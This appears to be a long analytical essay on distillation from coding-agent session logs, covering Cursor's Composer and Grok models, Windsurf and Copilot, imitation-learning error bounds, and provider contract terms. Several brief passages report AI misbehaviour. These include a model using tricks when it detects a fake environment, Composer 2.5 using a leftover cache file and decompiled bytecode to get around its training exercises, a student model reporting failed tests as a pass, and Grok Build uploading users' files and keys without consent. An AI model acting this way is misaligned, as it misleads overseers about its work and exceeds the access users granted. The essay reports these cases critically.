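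The later coding results fit this account better than they might seem to. They concern one kind of work that the training data covers thoroughly, and the base models had already learned to program. The researchers could also use tests to remove most failed runs, whereas ChatGPT's confident but wrong answers stayed in the 2023 data. The coding results do show that narrow imitation can produce a larger gain than the earlier work found, since style can't account for a rise from 7% to 40% on a benchmark that runs the code.

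The student model trained by Raoof and colleagues improved only from 28.9% to 32.4% on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On tests that require an agent to work through medical and financial tasks with tools, its score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% and from 9.3% to 44.0%. None of these tests guided the choice of training data. The student seems to have learned much more about working as an agent, such as how to look for information and when to stop, than about writing code. Session records contain many examples of this behaviour.

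### Why imitation falters on long tasks

Recorded sessions don't show how to recover from mistakes the teacher never made, so one mistake by the student model can ruin a whole task. For example, if the student runs the tests with a slightly wrong command and gets the message "no tests found", it may treat the lack of failures as a pass and report that the work is finished instead of correcting the command.

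Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on this kind of damage in 2010. They studied behavioural cloning, the name in robotics and machine learning for training a model to copy an expert's actions. For a task of $n$ steps, their bound is

$$C(\pi_\theta) \le C(\pi_T) + n^2 \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is the expected total cost of a run by the student ($\pi_\theta$) or the teacher ($\pi_T$), where each step costs between 0 and 1. We can read $C$ as the expected number of bad steps. The number $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the student acts differently from the teacher at a given step, averaged over the situations the teacher reaches.

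The square comes from the worst case, in which a single departure from the teacher's path can spoil up to $n$ steps. The student has about an $\varepsilon$ chance of departing at each of the $n$ steps. With 50 steps and a 1% chance per step, the bound allows for 25 extra bad steps. If the student could always recover immediately, the expected number would be $n\varepsilon$, or half a step.

We can also calculate how often the student would stay on the teacher's path throughout, if the 1% chance is the same at every step:

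$$(1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 0.605$$

If the model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, about 60% of 50-step runs and about 37% of 100-step runs would stay on course. Lowering that chance to 0.5% would keep 78% of the 50-step runs on course, so a small improvement per step makes a large difference in long sessions.

Many departures are harmless. A student that reads two files in a different order from Claude may do just as well, and an error message can help it recover from a mistake. The bound gives the worst possible result, and the percentages count departures rather than failures.

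Lauffer and colleagues looked for this drift in coding agents trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories. They ran two students and Claude on ten tasks, converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how far the students' histories were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. The students therefore ended up in different situations from Claude's, though not necessarily worse ones.

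The researchers' attempt to correct the drift gives better evidence that the drift does harm. The student began each task, and Claude took over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before Claude found and fixed it. The researchers trained the student only on Claude's turns, so it learned how Claude would continue from where the student had left off.

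The 32-billion-parameter student model scored 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 2,000 Claude runs. Training it on another 3,000 complete Claude runs raised its score to 36.0%. Training it instead on a smaller mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 complete runs raised its score to 39.0%.

A log of Claude's sessions doesn't normally contain such takeovers. To collect them deliberately, a tool company would have to send its student's unfinished work to Claude. It might also get some by chance if its tool lets users change models during a session, and developers frustrated with the company's own model switch to Claude partway through a task.

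### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning deals with drift differently, by having the student practise in the situations it reaches itself. Raoof and colleagues compared their imitation-trained model with two models trained from the same Qwen3-32B base by reinforcement learning alone, on about 4,500 examples each. They scored 39.4% and 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.1% for the base model and 54.0% for the imitation-trained model. *SWE-Lego* (2026) also used imitation alone and scored 52.6% with a Qwen3-32B student.

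The models differed in their tasks and in the amount of data, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the methods. It does show that a student can gain about half as much as the imitator on this benchmark without copying a teacher. But across all seven benchmarks in the study, the two models averaged about 27%, compared with 22.8% for the base and 44.8% for the imitator.

Imitation and reinforcement learning also work well together. Raoof and colleagues trained a smaller student on 10,000 imitation examples and then with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. It averaged 27.9% across the seven benchmarks, slightly above the 27.4% they got from 100,000 imitation examples alone. The imitation-only model was still better on SWE-bench Verified, at 38.9% against 31.9%.

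Training a student only on its own successful attempts is a poor substitute for full reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues found it ineffective in their main set-up, and in the Lauffer study it severely lowered the larger student's score. One reason is that a student can reach a solution after many pointless repetitions, and training then reinforces the repetitions along with the solution.

### Evidence from real users

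In the experiments with coding trajectories, researchers chose the tasks and ran the teacher model themselves. Published work on real agent sessions has mostly had other aims. Kim and colleagues turned sessions recorded with Claude Code and Codex into tests, and Baumann and colleagues propose using theirs for benchmarks, simulated users and better interaction design.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ordinary use of Tencent's coding product CodeBuddy. The model suggests short pieces of code as a developer types. The researchers recorded the text before and after the cursor, and the code the developer finally left between them. Another language model trimmed that code to the length of a single suggestion, and the researchers trained their model to produce the trimmed version.

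The main training set had 50,000 such examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's own developers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users. The share of all code that came from the model also rose slightly, so the higher acceptance rate can't be explained entirely by the model making suggestions only when it was confident. The researchers kept revising how they selected the data during those months, so it is hard to say how much any one change contributed.

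This is good evidence that a company can improve its product with records of everyday use. It is weaker evidence about copying Claude, because the student model learned from the code developers kept, whether a person or a model wrote it, and only had to produce short suggestions. A 60-step session is much harder to learn from, and its final code doesn't show which steps were useful.

### The dispute over how much distillation helps

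Anthropic and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open Olmo models, disagree about how much rival labs gain from copying Claude. Their arguments are also relevant to tool companies, although they may collect their data differently from the labs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) refers to the company's own research, which found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning. It says this took fewer exchanges than rivals had harvested, but it doesn't name a student model or benchmark, or give any scores. The harvesting campaigns it describes range from about 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so "fewer" could mean almost any number. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in persuading others that the copying matters.

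Even so, the claim is plausible for a weak student. Pan and colleagues gained 13.6 points from 491 trajectories, which contain roughly 9,300 model turns. If an exchange is one request and one reply, 9,300 turns is a small fraction of even the smallest of those campaigns.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert responded to Anthropic's first accusations, in February 2026. He thought the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on its next model. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had only 20 billion. He still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in these labs' success.

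Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation is becoming less important. He thinks copied outputs help most at the start of training, especially in a field that is new to the model. After that, a laboratory still has to do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning, and the student must generate its own attempts for the reinforcement learning. He adds that researchers have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, as the GPT-5.3-Codex result illustrates.

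He bases his case on experience of building models, public research and what is known about when models were released. He doesn't measure how much Claude's outputs contributed to any Chinese model, and outsiders can't easily do so. Copying may still be useful even if it adds little to the final score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that starting with a teacher's demonstrations, including coding work, made a later stage of on-policy distillation converge faster. A company might save time and computing power this way even if it would eventually have reached the same score without the demonstrations.

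Much of the disagreement arises because student models start with different levels of ability. The public experiments show large gains for models that initially solved 7% to 29% of SWE-bench Verified. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which was a better teacher than GPT-5.3-Codex in Raoof's comparison. A base model like that can already do much of what the small Qwen students had to learn, so we can't assume that Claude's sessions would improve it nearly as much. To find out, a company would need to train two copies of such a model, with the same reinforcement learning and other training, but include the sessions for only one. Neither Anthropic nor Lambert cites such a comparison.

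## What coding-tool companies have said about their training data

Cursor has said that trillions of tokens from its product were used to train Grok 4.5, and that they recorded developers working with coding agents. It hasn't said which models those agents ran on. Cursor's users could choose Claude or GPT, so the data may include a lot of work by both. But Cursor could also have used only sessions run by its own models.

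Its accounts of its earlier models are more detailed. Most of the training they describe uses text that the model in training wrote itself:

| Model | Session data that Cursor reports using | What ran the sessions | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Users' acceptances and rejections of its suggestions | Tab | Learning from reactions |
| Composer, as updated from live use | Whether users keep its edits or complain about them | Composer | Learning from reactions |
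| Composer 2 | Simulated sessions in Cursor's harness | Composer 2, during training | Tasks as environments |
| Composer 2.5 | Simulated sessions, with hints added where the model went wrong | Composer 2.5, during training | Tasks as environments, with the model as its own teacher |
| Grok 4.5 | Trillions of tokens, including developers' work with agents | Not stated | Probably imitation |

### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

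In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that the model's reinforcement learning took place in "realistic Cursor sessions". These were simulations, not recordings of customers. *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor ran a second copy of its servers so that functions such as code search would behave as they do for a customer.

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this realism matters because a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. He said the model then tries tricks to get a better reward.

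Cursor chose the training tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product. It could have identified those uses by counting types of request, without reusing anyone's session. The technical report's description of the tasks doesn't make clear whether Cursor reused customers' sessions. Cursor does say that it built its test set, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions.

The data from before the reinforcement learning is harder to trace. Cursor first put Kimi K2.5 through continued pretraining, a long stage in which an already trained model learns to predict the next token in a large new body of text. Cassano said this stage approached the scale of an original pretraining run and included web data as well as code. When the podcast's host, Sonya Huang, suggested that Cursor had enough data for this because so much code passes through its product, Cassano answered "Yeah." This is weak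 evidence that Cursor used product data in this stage, since it is a one-word reply to someone else's theory. It is also unclear whether any such data was customers' code, agents' replies or both.

The technical report describes the material as a large mix dominated by code. Cursor used most of the computing power on stretches of 32,000 tokens, then moved to stretches of up to 256,000, and finished with brief supervised fine-tuning on "targeted coding tasks". The invented shop session from earlier, at 180,000 tokens, would have to be cut into pieces to fit the first part, so most of this training suited source files better than whole sessions.

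The short supervised phase is the most likely place to find imitation of another model, but the report's description of it doesn't identify who or what wrote the examples. They could have come from Cursor's engineers, an earlier Composer model, an open model, Claude or GPT.

Even a small amount of data used early in training could affect the finished agent. Cursor tested how continued pretraining affects later reinforcement learning, using a smaller Qwen model. It trained three copies with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset and identical reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards during it. Session records could therefore help a model even if its reinforcement learning never used them.

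Benchmark scores can't show whether this happened. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2% and below GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. Continued pretraining on ordinary code, followed by extensive reinforcement learning, might account for the whole gain from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2, so a score close to Claude's isn't evidence that a model copied Claude.

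It is also unclear what judged Composer 2's attempts, because the technical report's account of the rewards doesn't name a judge. Cursor rewarded correct, succinct code that followed good engineering practice, and added rewards for coding style and communication. Tests that check whether code works can't easily check whether an explanation is clear. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, said on the same podcast that the reward in reinforcement learning may come from a language model acting as a judge, but he was describing the method in general. If Cursor used Claude or GPT as a judge, the provider's model influenced Composer 2 without Composer 2 copying any of its text.

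Cursor relied more on tasks it made itself to train Composer 2.5, and says it used 25 times as many of these synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. For one type of task, an agent receives a codebase with many tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest working. Composer 2.5 then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward. Creating these tasks doesn't require records of user sessions.

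Cursor's monitoring caught problems with the method. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface.

Cursor doesn't say which model did the deleting. If it was Claude or GPT, that model helped set the exercises, but Composer 2.5 still had to find its own solutions. Its self-teaching doesn't involve a rival's model unless one wrote the hints. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

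There is no public evidence that Cursor trained Composer 2 or Composer 2.5 on Claude's or GPT's outputs, but Cursor's descriptions of the two models don't rule it out.

### Grok 4.5

In April 2026, Cursor and SpaceX agreed to work together on training models, and SpaceX received an option to buy Cursor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, using "our combined data and training techniques". Grok 4.5 came out afterward, in July.

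Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* contains the most direct statement about using session records in any of these announcements. It describes "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" that capture how users interact with codebases and software tools. The model could learn from existing software, how developers work and "how agents interact with their environments". On another page, Cursor refers to "real developer-agent interactions", so the passage probably doesn't describe only simulated sessions.

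Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in a post reproduced on Backlist that a Grok base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training, and that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into a supplementary stage. He said fine-tuning was under way and reinforcement learning would start within days. The model was probably the base for Grok 4.5, though the post doesn't use that name.

If so, the training resembled continued pretraining, in which the model usually learns to predict every token, so the mask $m_i$ from the supervised loss is 1 throughout. A student trained this way on the shop session would learn to produce Claude's edits, the developer's complaint about gift cards, and the error messages from the tests. It would also be trained to reproduce any secret key in a configuration file. Neither Cursor nor Musk has said whether they masked any of the data.

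As a rough estimate, the data might include 133 billion tokens written by agents, assuming that "trillions" means two trillion tokens and that every session resembles the one about the shop, in which Claude wrote 12,000 of 180,000 tokens. That would take about 11 million sessions, which a popular tool could collect, since Liu and colleagues counted 13.5 million Copilot sessions in one week. If Claude ran one session in ten, it wrote about 13 billion of the agent-written tokens. For comparison, the whole fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

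The true figure could be far lower, because Cursor's total also includes an unknown proportion of existing software and may count the whole conversation again at every model call. If it does, then at the ratio of input to output that Liu and colleagues found, two trillion tokens would contain fewer than 2 billion written by agents. However, SpaceXAI may well have removed most of this repetition, since Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* reports that the company mentioned deduplication and quality scoring among its preparations.

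A broad sample of Cursor's sessions would almost certainly include work by Claude and GPT. Huang described Cursor before Composer 2 as a company that mostly enabled other people's coding agents, and Cassano didn't object. Older sessions would come largely from outside models.

Cursor could have left out sessions run by Claude or GPT, since it knows which model ran each one, and the providers' terms may have given it a reason to use only those run by Composer. It could also have kept the developers' code and removed the agents' messages. But Cursor says Grok 4.5 learned how agents work inside a codebase, which seems hard to learn from records without any of the agents' actions. If Cursor didn't filter sessions by model, it is therefore reasonable to guess that it trained on Claude's or GPT's outputs, though its statements don't establish this.

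OpenAI later decided to stop supplying Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes this to doubt that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, given OpenAI's experience with Musk's companies, so the decision doesn't settle the matter either.

Cursor also used frontier models, or at least knowledge of what they can do, in the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.5. It says many of the problems had to be too hard even for frontier models. The obvious way to check is to run those models on the problems, although Cursor doesn't say which ones it tried. If Claude failed at a problem, Cursor would know the problem was worth keeping, and it wouldn't need to train Grok 4.5 on what Claude had written. To build the environments, engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents did the rest. Cursor says it used its previous model for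 this.

Cursor accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data. Some CursorBench tasks come from that codebase, so the model had an unfair advantage on the test. Cursor left the model's CursorBench score out of its announcement, said it didn't know the exact effect, and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

A few months earlier, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* had said that building the test from engineers' sessions avoided contamination completely. If Cursor can overlook its own code, it could also overlook Claude sessions it meant to exclude. A promise to exclude data is more convincing if the company explains how it searched for that data and what it found.

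In *Model Drop*, handyai noted that SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its testing. A successor, Grok 4.7, has a card that covers benchmarks and safeguard tests. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. It doesn't mention Cursor's user data, so we can't tell whether Grok 4.7 was also trained on the Grok 4.5 dataset.

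### Customer data and SpaceX

Cursor and SpaceX were still separate companies when Grok 4.5 came out. Cursor (2026) announced that the purchase closed on August 14. By then, data from Cursor's customers had helped train a model that Cursor shared with another company.

A developer who let Cursor train on their data by leaving Privacy Mode off in 2025 might reasonably have expected it to train Tab and Composer, not a Grok model. In its announcement of Grok 4.5, Cursor doesn't say whether SpaceXAI received the session records or whether Cursor kept them on its own servers during the joint training. If Cursor kept its promise to Privacy Mode users, none of the records came from them.

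In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, in August. Cursor was developing Grok Bot while SpaceX was in the process of buying Cursor. Cursor's staff took the possibility seriously enough to investigate, but that doesn't prove that SpaceX received confidential data or trained on it.

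Confidentiality and distillation are separate questions, but the same record can raise both. If a customer's session with Claude reached SpaceX, it would contain both the customer's code and Claude's replies. A record of the customer's own documents would raise only the question of confidentiality.

SpaceXAI's own coding tool, Grok Build, had already copied users' whole codebases to cloud storage without asking or telling them, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. The upload included files that hold passwords and access keys, and the history of changes to the code. The newsletter saw no good reason to upload that history, but noted that it could help train a model.

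Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that, in one test, Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI responded by deleting customer data. Axios said it was unclear how long the company had stored the files, whether anyone had accessed them and how customers could verify the deletion. The upload is well documented, but it isn't evidence that SpaceXAI trained a model on the files.

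### Windsurf

Windsurf, which makes another AI code editor, released its first family of coding models, SWE-1, in May 2025. It said it had built them using what it learned from its heavily used editor. It organised the training data around a "shared timeline", a record of what the user and the AI each do as they work on the same code. The training also covered unfinished work and long tasks, which are common in real sessions but rare in collections of finished code.

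A timeline like this would contain the agent's actions as well as the user's. Windsurf's users could choose Claude or GPT to run the agent, so timelines taken from customers could include either model's work. Windsurf's description covers the structure of the data but not whether the examples came from customers, Windsurf's own models or simulations. SWE-1 might have imitated the recorded agents or used the timelines only as context for its own attempts.

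Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf later in 2025 and released SWE-1.5 that October. Its account is closer to Cursor's of Composer 2. Cognition started from an open model and trained it with reinforcement learning in Windsurf's own harness. Its staff created the tasks by hand to match the variety of real software work. This is the third of the four uses, with tasks as environments, except that the tasks didn't come from recorded sessions. As with Composer 2, we can't infer what went into the base model or who graded the results from the fact that the model learned from its own attempts.

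### GitHub Copilot

GitHub's 2026 policy change allows the company to use the outputs that individual users accept or modify in Copilot sessions, unless they opt out. It doesn't describe the training of a particular model.

Many of those outputs come from other companies' models. Claude ran more than half of the public cloud-agent sessions that Richards and colleagues collected, though its share may differ among the individual users whose data GitHub can use. If a developer on a Pro plan accepts an edit Claude wrote, the edit fits GitHub's description of an accepted output.

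The data would suit two of the four uses. GitHub could train a model to imitate accepted outputs, which would be indirect distillation if Claude had written them. It could also train the model to prefer a user's modified version of an output over the original.

The policy gives GitHub its users' permission to train on their data. It doesn't show what GitHub has trained on. Users can agree to share their own code and their reactions to Claude's edits, but GitHub's right to train on Claude's output depends on its agreement with Anthropic.

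## What the providers' terms forbid and whether they bind

The standard contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. These terms clearly cover a coding model trained to imitate Claude or GPT, but it is less certain how they apply to a model trained on users' reactions or on tasks rebuilt from old sessions. Even a clear breach could be hard to prove, and the damages may be small.

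### The clauses

Section D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bars customers from accessing Claude, or trying to, in order to build a "competing product or service", and it names the training of rival AI models as one example. Customers also may not try to reverse engineer or duplicate the services, or support anyone else's attempt to do any of these things. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the terms June 17, 2025, and they were still on Anthropic's site in November 2026.

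Under Section 3.3(e) of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). OpenAI's version for US government agencies, approved in April 2026, has an identical clause, so the current standard agreement very probably has it too.

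An April 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* states that developers may not "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". The current terms date from March 23, 2026, and an automated summary in ConductAtlas's *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists developing competing models among the prohibited uses.

The differences in wording matter for indirect distillation because OpenAI restricts what customers do with the output, whenever they do it, while Anthropic restricts the purpose for which they access Claude. Suppose Claude fixes the online shop's discount bug in January, and the tool company first thinks of training on the session in June. The company could argue that it accessed Claude to help a paying customer, not to train a model. That argument would be much weaker for sessions recorded after the company had decided to train on them, because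 each request would then serve both purposes.

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help article online in July 2026, treats any training of a competing model on Claude's outputs as a breach of the terms, without drawing this distinction. The article shows how Anthropic reads its clause, but the contract doesn't name it as part of the agreement. Courts often resolve an ambiguous clause against the company that drafted it, but Anthropic's terms provide that neither side counts as the drafter.

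### Customers own the output

Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers ownership of what the models write for them, so a customer can sell code that Claude wrote or put it in a product. A ban on training can still apply, because a contract can limit what people do with things they own. For example, someone who buys a house can promise the seller not to open a shop in it.

Anthropic transfers any rights it has in the output "[s]ubject to Customer's compliance with these Terms", a condition that OpenAI's agreement lacks. If a tool company trained a competing model on Claude's sessions, Anthropic could argue that the transfer had failed and it still owned the rights. This argument helps only if Anthropic had rights to transfer, and its terms cover its interest only "if any" exists.

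In the United States, a model's output may have no copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2026. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human involvement would be enough. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make someone the author of what an AI system produces, according to the legal site Terms.Law.

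If the developer wrote only "fix this failing test", nobody is likely to own a copyright in Claude's fix. A developer who rewrites part of the fix may own copyright in that part. The tool company needs the developer's permission to use it, but Anthropic has no claim to it.

### Exceptions that outsiders can't see

Anthropic allows exceptions that it has "expressly approved". This wording follows the bans on training competing models and reselling the services, so it could be read as applying only to resale. But Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) had the same ban and exception without mentioning resale, so the exception must have covered building competing products and training competing models. Anthropic presumably didn't mean to remove that exception when it added resale. Its help article also refers to "written permission" to train or develop models.

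Anthropic has published one standing exception to the ban, in its *Service Specific Terms*. Customers can train on Anthropic's fine-tuning service, as long as they train only for use of that service. OpenAI similarly allows customers to use GPT's outputs to fine-tune OpenAI models on OpenAI's platform. Neither exception would cover Cursor training Kimi K2.5 on its own servers.

A large customer may also have negotiated terms that aren't public. A signed OpenAI order form overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict, and Anthropic accepts changes made in writing and signed by both sides. OpenAI's agreement for the US government, for example, removes OpenAI's right to suspend service for an ordinary breach and no longer requires the customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues, but it keeps the ban on competing models unchanged.

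Cursor, Windsurf or GitHub could have negotiated permission to train on some outputs, perhaps for certain models or for a fee, or they could have accepted stricter terms than the published ones. OpenAI's standard agreement bars either side from making public statements about the agreement or their relationship without written permission, so a tool company with an exemption might not be free to disclose it.

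If Cursor turned out to have trained on Claude's sessions, we would know that it had done something the standard terms forbid, but not that it had broken its own contract. That contract might permit the training, and if a company hasn't mentioned having such permission, that is very little evidence that it doesn't have it.

### What counts as competing

ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* points out that Anthropic doesn't define a "competing product or service". Read literally, the phrase covers Cursor, because Cursor competes with Claude Code. But Anthropic sells Claude to Cursor, and its terms let customers use Claude "to power products and services". Anthropic must either have approved Cursor's use or read the ban on competing products more narrowly than its wording suggests.

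The literal reading would also cover everyday engineering. If a programmer at Cursor asked Claude to fix a bug in the software that trains Composer, Cursor would be accessing Claude to help build a competing model, even if none of Claude's text went into the training data. OpenAI's clause would cover similar work if "use Output to develop" a model includes using code that GPT wrote for the training system. The wording would let a provider object, though a company that sells a general coding assistant can hardly expect its customers in the software industry never to use it on a rival product.

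A coding model for sale is easier to classify as a competing product. Composer appears in the same menu as Claude and GPT and does the same kind of work, so each task a user gives to Composer is one that Claude or GPT might have done. Composer competes with them even though Cursor is also a customer of their providers and Composer is cheaper and somewhat weaker. Training on a session counts as building a competing product even if Cursor already had a coding model when it collected the session, because building a product includes improving it.

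The terms are less clear about narrower models. Tab suggests the developer's next edit, and a provider that doesn't sell such a model might not count it as a competitor. Anthropic's help article permits customers to train summarisation, search and classification tools on Claude's outputs, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The article doesn't mention coding models, but an agent that can write any program and explain its work seems much closer to the prohibited group.

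The article also prohibits "[u]sing Outputs as training targets for models". Read literally, that would cover both supervised fine-tuning and training a permitted sentiment classifier on Claude's labels, so the article makes sense only if Anthropic means targets for competing models.

### How the clauses apply to the four uses

The table covers the case where the student is a coding model for sale, the company has no special permission, and the sessions came through the company's own account with the provider.

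| Use of a session | Anthropic's clause | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the model's text | Barred, though the company could argue about sessions recorded before it planned to train | Plainly barred |
| Learning from acceptances, rejections and edits | Arguable, and weakest if the student learns the accepted text | Barred if the training uses the model's text; arguable if it uses only scores from an in-house classifier |
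| Rebuilding the task as an environment | Probably allowed if the model's solution doesn't shape the tests | Probably allowed on the same condition |
| Grading or cleaning data with the provider's model | Plainly barred | Plainly barred |

In the shop session, imitation would use Claude's 12,000 tokens as targets. Masking the 1,000 tokens of wasted searches wouldn't change how the terms apply, since the other 11,000 would still be targets. Continued pretraining on whole sessions would raise the same problem.

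Reactions are harder to classify because the developer and the model both contribute to them. Anthropic defines outputs as responses generated by its services, which clearly excludes a press of the Tab key. But a record that a developer accepted an edit is of little use without the edit itself. If the company fine-tunes its model on the six accepted edits, it is training the model to imitate Claude, using the developer's approval to select the examples.

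The preference loss uses Claude's edit as an example of what to avoid. This still uses output to develop a model, so OpenAI's wording would cover the same method applied to GPT's edits. Whether Anthropic's wording covers it is more debatable, because the student isn't learning to reproduce Claude's text and the developer supplied the better version.

A company could also train a classifier to predict which edits users will accept, then use its scores to train the coding model. OpenAI allows customers to develop classifiers from its outputs if they don't distribute or sell them, so the company could build the classifier and keep it in-house. The agreement doesn't settle whether the company could then use the scores to improve a competing model. OpenAI could argue that this still uses GPT's output, only less directly. The company could answer that the scores come from its own permitted model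 and reflect what users like.

The tool company has its strongest case when it rebuilds the task, deleting everything Claude did and having its student model start again. The shop's code and the request about discount codes are inputs, and the contracts leave the rights in inputs with the customer. The complaint that an edit "breaks gift cards" is also an input, even though the developer wrote it in response to Claude.

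The case gets weaker if the company uses Claude's answer in the training material, for example by writing tests to match Claude's fix or using the finished code as the reference solution. The starting code could also contain functions that Claude wrote in earlier sessions. A provider seems unlikely to object to that, since so much commercial code now includes AI-written parts, but a strict reading of OpenAI's clause might cover it.

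Grading puts the least of Claude's text into the student, but it may be the clearest breach of Anthropic's terms. The company would be sending Claude requests to train a competing model, with no customer waiting for an answer, so it couldn't argue that it had accessed Claude for another reason. If GPT is the grader, its labels are output, and OpenAI's ban covers using them to train a rival coding model. OpenAI's exception for classifiers doesn't apply, because the model being trained writes code.

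The same reasoning could apply if a company runs Claude on candidate training problems to find the hard ones, since the company is accessing Claude to help train a competitor. But companies routinely test rivals' models, and the student model wouldn't train on Claude's answers.

### Would a court enforce the ban?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubted that the providers' terms are enforceable. They found that model makers had suspended accounts, but that none had by then gone to court for damages or an injunction over such terms. They argued that outputs and model weights largely lack copyright, so a provider may have nothing to license. They thought bans on competition were even harder to enforce than rules against harmful use.

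Part of their argument concerns preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights. If Congress has left AI outputs free to copy, a company arguably shouldn't be able to recreate copyright through its terms of service.

US courts have disagreed on whether a company can use contract terms to restrict copying of material in which it holds no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a buyer of a telephone directory on CD-ROM put its listings online and charged for access. The appeals court assumed that the listings had no copyright but still enforced the licence that came in the box. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims over the scraping and sale of public posts. He thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system through its terms.

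A tool company looks more like the buyer in *ProCD* than like the scraper. It has an account, pays for every token, and may have negotiated its contract with lawyers on both sides. The promise is also narrower than copyright, because the company can freely copy and sell the code Claude writes. A court could reasonably treat it as an ordinary promise between two businesses. But a Chicago court decided *ProCD*, and California courts don't have to follow it.

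The terms could also be challenged under California law, which governs both contracts for US customers. A state statute voids contracts that stop people from engaging in a lawful business. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court ruled that courts should judge such restrictions between businesses by their effect on competition, rather than strike them all down.

A ban on copying outputs might well pass that test, because Cursor could still make Composer by starting from an open model and training it on that model's own attempts. Cursor could also use open models as teachers, two of which produced better students than GPT-5.3-Codex in the comparison by Raoof and colleagues. The broader ban on building any competing product with Claude is more likely to fail. It could prevent a rival from using an ordinary software tool, and the effect on competition would be greater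 if every leading provider imposed the same rule.

Courts may rarely rule on these terms because both contracts send most disputes to private arbitration, whose decisions don't bind other companies and often stay confidential. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an injunction. OpenAI's terms allow such requests to stop unauthorized use of its services, but a customer could argue that training on old records isn't use of the services.

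### After the contract ends

If a provider stops supplying a tool company, the company may still have years of sessions. OpenAI's agreement lists the clauses that continue after it ends, and the ban on competing models isn't among them. A former customer could argue that it may now train on the sessions it kept. OpenAI could reply that termination doesn't affect obligations that have already accrued, and that the ban attached to each output when GPT wrote it.

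Anthropic's list of surviving clauses also omits the ban, but it includes any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose". Anthropic's position is stronger because a ban on training that ended with the subscription would do little to protect it. Still, neither company settled the question by naming the ban in its list, which is surprising.

### People who never signed

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a researcher trains a model on Claude sessions downloaded from public logs on GitHub, Anthropic can't enforce D.4 against the researcher unless they are also a customer. Even a customer may not have breached D.4 in this case, because they didn't access Claude to get the sessions.

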